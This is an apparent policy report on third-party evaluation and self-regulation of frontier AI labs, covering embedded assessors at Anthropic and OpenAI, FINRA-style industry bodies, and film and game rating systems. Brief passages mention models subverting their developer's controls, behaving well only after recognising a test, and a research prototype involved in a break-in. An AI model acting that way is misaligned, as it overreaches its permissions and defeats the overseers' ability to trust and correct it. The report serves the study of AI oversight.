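METR had already been investigating since August how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks conducting about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times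 depending on the method. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

That comes to about 28 person-weeks of work on a single question. METR would have needed about fourteen people to finish it within a 14-day window, and probably more, because each round of interviews raises new questions.

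Access to internal documents led to at least one finding that prompting could not have produced. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated from figures in the private one that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

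OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors. Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

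The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator and host | Staff and duration | What they can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, since October 2026 | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people for 4 months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs confirmation for what employees tell it |
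| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind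 of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restriction on conversations seems more damaging than the missing Slack access. An evaluator who reads only what the company selects will struggle to notice what is missing. An employee with doubts is the person most likely to point it out, but will be especially reluctant to do so if management knows about the conversation in advance. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

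### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before it could post its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Amodei called for evaluators to be free to publish their main conclusions unedited, and OpenAI took a similar position within days. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

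Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought strict limits on what reviewers could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that reviewers working in their offices would carry trade secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having lab staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two labs at once. Anthropic responded that evaluators it had worked with before already chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details.

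The first major report under the new arrangements, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. According to the report, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

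That right matters because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. They still cannot check the reasoning, and in this case the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. Apollo secured similar terms at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo must either independently establish anything it learns in conversation or get a formal statement from OpenAI, and it can say so if OpenAI declines to give one.

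The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. If Transluce found a dangerous tendency in a prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, its public report could not mention it. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of OpenAI's own governance. Khan would instead have companies send unredacted reports to a regulator.

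### Rivals compared with independent evaluators

Rival developers are well placed to test a model because they build frontier models themselves, know where such models tend to fail, and have large teams with tests ready to run. They also want to find faults. An independent evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill may be tempted to soften a criticism, whereas a competitor would be pleased to publish it and could even exaggerate it.

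The 2025 exercise only partly supports the claim about skill. OpenAI found the tests easy to run on Claude, and they revealed real weaknesses. But its grader misjudged Claude's style of refusal, and OpenAI suggested that bodies such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute were well placed to standardise the testing software.

A developer can also cut off a competitor's access abruptly. In August 2025, the month the two reports came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

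Independent evaluators have no competing product, but they may not be fully independent of the developers they test. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties could legally audit a client.

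Financial dependence seems to be less of a problem for METR, which says it accepted no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the preceding months. Transluce is also not taking money from OpenAI for its pilot. Dependence could be a bigger problem with commercial evaluators, since Anthropic itself holds that an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates.

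The strongest reason to prefer independent testers is that they can get access that a competitor never will. Anthropic redacted METR's report so that other developers would not benefit from it, and it would be unlikely to show xAI or OpenAI the same evidence before a launch. Rivals can still add more and different tests of a finished model, which helps find jailbreaks and dangerous skills. But it takes people inside the company to investigate how a model was trained, how it is used internally, and whether it is behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

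Neither kind of tester can currently stop a release. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the board committee, but the published terms give it no power to delay a model's release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little effect on the company's decisions.

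## A permanent industry body modelled on financial self-regulation

Several proposals would set up a permanent industry body with more power than rival reviewers or embedded evaluators have. Most borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, but the law requires brokers to join it and a government agency can overrule it.

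### How FINRA works

Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has worked through self-regulatory organisations since 1934. Companies listing their shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but every brokerage firm and individual broker must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, which comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's.

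FINRA writes the rules on how brokers treat customers, supervise their staff, keep records and prevent money laundering. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger revisions need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself but rarely does, as Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

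To enforce the rules, FINRA examines its members' operations and investigates suspected breaches. It can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. There isn't a more lenient regulator for a barred firm to join.

The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's board to be independent of the industry. The board currently has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors, who must have a current or recent association with one.

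### What critics say about FINRA

Critics mainly complain that FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over investors, and that whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are so low that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

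FINRA has also been slow to use a newer power, which lets it label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. It labelled no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting searched public records of customer complaints, regulatory problems and links to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it may have an interest in finding lax supervision. But even if it was wrong about most of the 13, FINRA should have labelled a few.

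Thomas argues that a century of scandals has improved the model. In 1994 it emerged that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards, with seats for the public. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA set up a whistleblower office. Other complaints remain unresolved, including that FINRA is not transparent enough and can spend the fines it collects.

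In both scandals, the reforms came after investors had lost money. That may be tolerable in finance, where a court can order compensation, but it would be much worse if an AI regulator's first failure let through a model that helped someone start an epidemic. The reform after the first scandal also came from the SEC, so an industry body without a government supervisor could not count on a similar one.

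### Google's plan and Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, modelled on FINRA and placed under a federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The initial threshold could be 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, but Google considers this a poor measure of risk and wants to replace it promptly with a test of capabilities.

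At first the FARO would mostly check procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Audits of whether models meet common technical standards would begin once those standards existed.

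The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, the technical summaries that developers publish with their models. Developers could respond to the findings before the auditors finalised their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026) describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. An auditor working under these terms would see far less than METR saw at Anthropic.

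Hassabis's essay of 14 July went further, because the new body would test the models themselves. According to Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, it would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
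3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, for signs of deception and for attempts to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities that turn up.
5. Once the tests have proved effective, passing them becomes a condition of deploying a frontier model in the United States.

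The body would update its tests about every three months. At first it would consult the labs on them, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. This addresses the overfitting that worries Musk, and a permanent staff could guard against it more easily than competitors who see each other's prompts.

Industry would provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but Hassabis does not say how many seats the labs would get. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs, perhaps through something like the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Startups and universities whose models fell below the thresholds would be exempt.

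"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model three days before launch would still comply. Kahn describes the period as "at least 30 days", which would be much stricter. A minimum seems more useful, given that METR struggled to test o3 in the time it had.

Hassabis told Axios that the other lab leaders agreed "at a high level" and that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Altman called the plan "thoughtful". Even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a precise roadmap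 for making the tests mandatory.

Bengio's objection points to a real weakness. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they are "shown to be effective and robust", but doesn't say who would judge that or by when. If the body's own board decided, the labs could have a say in when the tests became compulsory for them. A deadline in law would be safer, perhaps one that the supervising agency could postpone if the tests turned out to be poor.

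The Council on Foreign Relations raised security problems that FINRA never had to solve. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be national security secrets. The Council therefore recommended deciding, before the first such finding, what to publish, what to tell only the lab and what to classify. It also compared labs that fund their own evaluators to companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

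Its remedy was to split the work between separate institutions. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means, and the labs would fund shared testing tools. Research institutes and civil-society groups would then run the evaluations, under agreements that tied the labs' funding to access, including access to models the labs use only internally. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but several institutions would have to coordinate within the few weeks before a release.

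### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an AI regulator that the SEC would supervise. Thomas thought the SEC had unmatched experience overseeing such bodies but lacked the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

The draft executive order stalled before the end of the summer. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. This fits Gold's report that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against a standards body. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree within the industry before the government got further involved. So the three companies lost federal oversight partly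 because the government declined to provide it, and a later administration could still add it.

Representatives of the three companies had been meeting regularly since July, according to 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026). Their planned body has the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its main functions would be to support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors.

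As of late September, the working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing office, already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources and wanted to supplement its tests, but they had not settled how to divide the work.

Membership was also undecided. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the first round would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, but that the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The founders would have drafted those standards without these competitors, and the authority could not make them submit to an evaluation without a law behind it.

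The people under discussion for the leadership included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The three companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

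These candidates have credibility and expertise, but the two scientists would also have conflicts of interest. METR would presumably seek accreditation from the authority, so Barnes would have to stay out of that decision. Christiano helps to govern the foundation behind one of the three companies. Most people qualified for such a job probably have similar ties because the field is small. This supports FINRA's approach of defining independence in writing and reserving a majority of seats for people who meet the definition.

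Stan reports that the labs based their plan on FINRA, but the plan as reported lacks most of what gives FINRA its power. No law would require anyone to join, no agency would approve the rules, and a developer that broke them could not appeal to a public authority or a court, as a broker can.

The small number of founders could also make the authority fragile. If the three companies split its costs equally, any of them could take away a third of the budget by leaving, and the staff would know this whenever they had to criticise one of them. By contrast, FINRA's average member accounts for less than $430,000 of a $1.3 billion budget and can't leave without giving up its business.

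All three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has set up a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety. Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO" that lacks only legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The planned authority would be able to do more than the Forum, possibly including taking part in tests. Nobody seems to have explained why the three companies want a second organisation instead of strengthening the Forum. One plausible reason is that they can move faster without Meta, a Forum member whose chief executive opposes the idea.

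A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public worry. The authority could still be useful without strong powers. For example, common rules for reporting incidents would let outsiders compare the labs, and accrediting auditors could keep developers from hiring lenient ones.

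In early December it was unclear whether the founders would still launch by early 2027, or whether they had settled the questions of membership and testing.

### The case for compulsory membership

Thomas had proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI in April, before either Google or Hassabis. Thomas argued that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors, so each company has a reason to cut corners even if all of them would prefer higher standards. A rule that binds every developer removes this disadvantage.

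A direct regulator could also impose such a rule. Thomas prefers an industry body because the companies know the most about their own models, can pay market salaries and can change rules faster than Congress. Liability after the fact would not be enough, since a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer can pay.

In Thomas's example, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would then have to submit the results of specified further tests before releasing it. If these were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the organisation could suspend the model and fine the developer, with the force of federal law. The supervising agency could sue if the organisation failed to act.

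In July Thomas worked out the design in more detail. The supervisor would be a new agency in the Commerce Department, built around CAISI's testing staff. It would decide which developers had to join, because existing members would be tempted to set the membership criteria to suit themselves. It could also request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the organisation's response was inadequate. Without that threat, the organisation might write one set of rules that met the minimum in the statute and then stop.

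Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. In April Thomas wanted to give every company a seat, but by July preferred to let the companies elect fewer representatives. That would make it harder for one company to push through rules that mainly helped itself.

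Thomas also relies on the board to protect the organisation from politics. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent federal agencies at will, so the supervisor would follow the party in power. Only the board could remove its own members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. But an administration hostile to regulation could have the supervisor veto the board's rules, so these safeguards protect the board's members more than their decisions.

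Rules would take longer to update under the later design. In April, Thomas wanted minor changes, such as updates to test benchmarks, to take effect immediately, as they do at FINRA. The July version requires the supervisor to approve every new rule, because courts do not let private bodies make binding rules without government approval. If this requirement covers new tests, a test for a newly discovered hacking ability might have to wait for official approval. Congress could reduce the delay by setting short deadlines for approval.

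Unlike Hassabis's proposal, Thomas's would require even models that a developer uses only internally to pass safety tests before staff could use them. This rule might have applied to the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in, depending on whether running a model in an evaluation counts as using it.

Foreign developers would have to meet the rules without a vote on them. Cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model until the organisation had certified it. For open-weight models like Kimi K3, the supervisor would test models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company that offered one in the United States would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas accepts that this would control businesses better than individuals, who could still download any open-weight model.

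The organisation should not be difficult to fund. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. If the organisation hired 200 of them and had twelve members, the salaries would come to about $17 million per member a year, which is very little for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power. Rather than charge members directly, Thomas would impose a levy on computing providers, so that no single developer could use its contribution as leverage.

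Industry capture is a bigger problem, and Thomas and the critics of self-regulation disagree about how the small number of developers affects it. Thomas thinks the small number helps, because Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers but a supervisor can watch a dozen AI companies closely. The companies would also want the organisation to examine their rivals. But FINRA can bar one brokerage without disturbing the market, whereas suspending the main model of a company like OpenAI would disrupt many businesses at once. An AI body would therefore probably be more reluctant than FINRA to use its strongest sanction, and FINRA's critics already think FINRA is too lenient.

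Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give a direct regulator the same advantages, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. The practical objection is that Congress has never done so, but has repeatedly created supervised industry bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

### Competing private regulators

Another proposal would replace the single body with several private regulators. The government would authorise and oversee them, and developers could join whichever one they chose, or none. Each regulator would check that its members met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, members would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models.

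Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. If the developer belonged to an authorised regulator and had met its standard, the protection would defeat the claim. The protection covers only misuse by users, so it would presumably not help a developer whose own AI agents broke into the hospital's computers during a test.

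Having several regulators is attractive because nobody yet knows the best way to check a frontier model. One regulator might rely on intensive testing before release and another on continuous monitoring, and they could compete on cost and quality. A single body that chose the wrong method would impose it on the whole industry.

Developers might choose whichever regulator demanded the least of them. To prevent this, the government could withdraw a regulator's authorisation after a serious failure by one member, which would end the protection of all its members. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless members.

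Thomas doubts that this would work for regulators with only a few members, because the members would put little peer pressure on one another. Requiring a minimum number of members would help, but Thomas thinks it would make each regulator much like an ordinary self-regulatory organisation. It would also leave little room for competition between regulators. If there are about a dozen frontier developers and each regulator needs at least four, there can be at most three regulators.

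A developer could also stay out and accept the risk of being sued. Companies that expected to fail the standard, or that had too little money to be worth suing, would be the most likely to do so. Thomas makes a similar criticism of SB 813, a California bill that would offer liability benefits to developers who pass checks by licensed private verifiers. Because the scheme would be voluntary, it could not stop competitors from undercutting each other on safety.

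Regulatory markets, a related idea, avoid this problem by requiring a licensed auditor's approval for deployment. The government would set the outcomes that auditors must achieve and let them choose the methods. But to check whether an auditor's results were valid, the government would have to run its own tests, and Thomas objects that this would duplicate the auditors' work. Spot checks on a sample of models might be enough, although so few frontier models are released each year that the sample would have to include a large share of them.

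### The designs compared

The Standards Authority is the only one of these designs that companies are known to be setting up, and it is the least defined.

| Design | Who must join | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who oversees the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Companies that have developed a frontier model | The FARO, though developers start with their own frameworks | Developers at first, with annual audits of procedure | Not specified | A federal agency, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy |
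| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody at first; later, frontier models must pass its tests to enter the US market | The body, at first in consultation with the labs | The body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | Nobody at first; later, failing the tests would keep a model off the US market | The federal government |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided, with no legal compulsion | The authority | Third parties, and perhaps the authority itself | No reported power to block | No government agency |
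| Thomas's supervised SRO | All US frontier developers, except that open-weight models come under the supervisor's own rules | The SRO, with the supervisor's approval | The SRO's examiners | The SRO, with the supervisor as a backstop | A new agency in the Commerce Department |
| Competing private regulators | Nobody, but members get protection from some lawsuits | Each private regulator | Each regulator checks its own members | Nobody, though a developer can lose its protection | The government, which can withdraw authorisation |

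Thomas's design would give an outside body the clearest power to stop a release, but it needs an act of Congress. Until Congress passes one, Thomas suggests, the president could set up a provisional version under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise voluntary agreements between companies. CAISI would approve the provisional body's testing guidelines, and federal agencies would buy AI only from developers that followed them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could bring the Standards Authority into such an arrangement, but the arrangement would again need support from a White House that let the last draft order lapse.

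## How film and game ratings work, and how well

A rating body does less than FINRA, which regulates how firms behave. It sorts finished products into published categories, mostly by age, and leaves the buyer to decide. The best-known example is the American film rating system, which the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the large studios, introduced in 1968. The proposal to classify AI products borrows from this system.

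### Why Hollywood replaced the Hays Code

In 1907 Chicago gave its police chief the power to review films before the public saw them, and several US states soon set up censorship boards. The studios tried to head off government censorship by censoring themselves (Piepenburg, 2018, *Not Yet Rated*). In 1930 they adopted the Motion Picture Production Code, usually called the Hays Code after Will Hays, the president of their trade body. The Code did not distinguish between adults and children, so a film was either approved for everyone or not approved at all.

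By the 1960s the Code was failing. An antitrust ruling in 1948 had ended the large studios' control over cinemas, audiences wanted more realism, and films such as *Some Like It Hot* succeeded without approval. The courts were also restricting government censorship. In spring 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Dallas ordinance under which a city board decided which films were unsuitable for under-16s. The Court found the wording too vague but did not object to a city classifying films by age.

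Jack Valenti, the MPA's president, believed that as many as forty local boards were ready to start classifying films, and a senator was pushing for a national system. By that autumn the MPA had its own ratings. The studios also stood to gain from age ratings, which let them make films for adults that the Code would have forbidden.

### From submission to screen

The studio submits the finished film to the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), a division of the MPA, and pays a fee that depends on the film's cost and the company's income. The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) set out what happens next:

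1. A group of raters watches the film. Each fills in a preliminary ballot, the group discusses the film and agrees on a rating, and each rater then records the reasons on a final ballot.
2. CARA offers the studio a rating and, for anything above G, a short description of the content behind it, such as "intense sequences of sci-fi violence".
3. The studio accepts the rating, re-edits the film and submits it again, or appeals.
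4. Once the studio accepts, every copy it releases of that version must be identical to the one the raters saw.

Three of the five ratings, G, PG and PG-13, only advise parents, so a ten-year-old can buy a ticket to a PG-13 film alone. Under-17s need a parent or adult guardian to see an R-rated film, and cinemas should not admit anyone aged 17 or under to an NC-17 film.

The raters are parents with no other connection to the entertainment industry. They must have a child between five and fifteen when they join, and they serve for up to seven years. CARA asks them how most American parents would rate the film, not what harms children. A few rules are more mechanical. One use of a harsh sexual swear word as an expletive requires at least a PG-13, and a second requires an R, unless two-thirds of the raters think most parents would accept a PG-13.

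Only a film's producer or distributor can appeal its rating, and only to get the next less restrictive one. A parents' group that thinks a rating is too lenient cannot appeal. The appeals board consists mostly of people from studios and cinema chains, and two-thirds of those voting must find a rating "clearly erroneous" to overturn it. Cutting a few seconds from the film is probably easier than persuading them. In 2022 the board split evenly over *Infinity Pool*, so the film kept its NC-17, but the next year it overturned the R for *Asteroid City*, according to the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA). CARA rates about 500 to 600 films a year and usually hears fewer than five appeals, according to its *CARA Appeals Board Upholds 'R' Rating for "The 4:30 Movie"* (2024).

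The MPA's member studios must submit every film they intend for American cinemas for rating. Other companies can release a film unrated but will struggle to get it shown. Piepenburg, citing a 1981 newspaper article, writes that about 85% of cinemas belong to the cinema owners' association, whose members refuse unrated films. The cinemas check ages as a matter of policy, not law. Courts have mostly refused to let legislatures rely on the MPA's ratings.

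The MPA owns the rating symbols as trademarks, so it can sue a company that puts a PG-13 on a film CARA has not rated. If a distributor breaks the rules, the MPA and the cinema owners' association can revoke a film's rating or suspend the distributor from the system for up to 90 days.

### Britain's film board and America's games board

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) is also a non-governmental body, but the law gives its decisions much more force. Local councils license British cinemas and can overrule the BBFC on what they show, though they rarely do. The Video Recordings Act 1984 makes it an offence to sell most films on disc without a BBFC classification, or to sell a classified disc to a child below the stated age.

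The BBFC uses professional compliance officers instead of a panel of parents. In 2025 they classified 1,315 films for cinemas, the most in the board's 113-year history, according to the BBFC (2026). At that pace they could not watch everything on the streaming services, so the board has made voluntary agreements with those companies. Netflix has rated its own British catalogue under the BBFC's guidelines for five years. Prime Video began doing the same in July 2025 after a one-year pilot, and the BBFC audits Prime Video's decisions and trains its staff. For HBO Max's British launch in March 2026, the BBFC used an AI tool to flag violence, nudity and strong language across the catalogue. BBFC staff still decided each rating and finished in six months. The BBFC says the work would otherwise have taken about 1,570 working days of officers' time.

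American games companies set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994. Its raters cannot play every game to the end, so it depends on what publishers disclose. As ESRB's *Ratings Process* explains, the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire and sends a video of typical play and the most extreme content, including relevant material that players cannot normally reach. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. After release, testers may play the game to check that the publisher disclosed everything. A publisher that did not can be fined up to $1 million. Publishers agree to these terms by contract.

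For games sold only as downloads, software assigns the rating from the developer's answers to an online questionnaire. The questionnaire comes from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), and the ESRB shares it with rating bodies elsewhere. Nobody at the ESRB looks at the content before the rating is assigned, but the ESRB can test the game later and correct the label. Correcting a label is much easier online than on printed boxes, but some children may already have played the game by then.

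Retailers enforce the ESRB's age limits voluntarily. In 2006 the ESRB and large retailers formed a council whose members agree to two rounds of undercover checks a year. ESRB's *UPDATE Fall 2019* lists the members as Amazon, Best Buy, GameStop, Target and Walmart. GamesRadar's *Bill would legally enforce ESRB ratings* noted that few if any major retailers stock games rated Adults Only, so publishers have a strong reason to edit a game to get an M rating, which is for players aged 17 and over.

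### Sales to minors

The best evidence on enforcement comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency with no stake in the sales. From 2000 it repeatedly sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to cinemas and shops to try to buy things meant for older customers. In the first round, shops refused to sell them M-rated games only 16% of the time, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. Results for later rounds come from the FTC (2008), eSchool News' *FTC violent content still marketed to kids* (2009), and the FTC's announcement of its 2012 survey. The table gives the share of teenagers who bought each product.

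| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated DVDs | Music CDs with an explicit-content label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 71% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | About half | About half |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | Over half | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | About a third | 38% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 47% |

Sales of M-rated games to minors fell by half in the two years after the ESRB and the retailers began their own checks. The timing doesn't prove that the checks caused the fall, but another result supports that explanation. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game, yet sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of the teenagers who tried to buy one. Both products were for people aged 17 and over. Target's cashiers could evidently turn teenagers away when the company made it a priority.

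The results for individual chains are less certain. In 2008 the teenagers made 250 attempts to buy cinema tickets. National Amusements sold them tickets on 13% of visits and Kerasotes Theaters on 80%, but each chain was visited only 15 times. With so few visits, the true rate could have been from about 2% to 40% at National Amusements and from 52% to 96% at Kerasotes. These two chains did differ, but the ranking of the chains between them could easily be due to chance.

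The 2012 survey is also old, and it tested shops when many people still bought games in boxes. The FTC had already pointed out in 2009 that children could use gift cards to buy games online, and that most mobile games had no ESRB rating. The ESRB's own audit in autumn 2019 found that stores followed their policies 86% of the time, which is close to the FTC's last figure, although the ESRB has an interest in a good result.

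Accurate ratings and careful cashiers also do little if studios advertise the films to children anyway. Piepenburg reports that in 2000 the FTC looked at 44 films rated R for violence and found that studios had aimed 80% of them at under-17s. In 2009 it found that studios were still marketing violent PG-13 films to children under 13. The FTC said the games industry had the "strongest self-regulatory code" of the entertainment industries it studied.

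### Whether ratings became more lenient

In 2013 researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ohio State University published a study of gun violence in 945 top-grossing films released since 1950 (Los Angeles Times, *Rising movie gun violence gives rise to concerns over movie ratings*, 2013). In 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, popular PG-13 films had about as much gun violence as films rated G or PG. By 2009 they rivalled R-rated films, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. *The Terminator* was rated R in 1984, but a more violent sequel later got a PG-13 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Movie ratings growing more lax, researchers find*, 2013).

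A later update covered 15 of the 30 top-grossing films in each year from 2013 to 2015. According to CNN's *Gun violence keeps rising in PG-13 movies, study says*, the researchers divided each film into five-minute segments and recorded whether a character shot at somebody. Gun violence in PG-13 films had continued to rise and still exceeded that in R-rated films.

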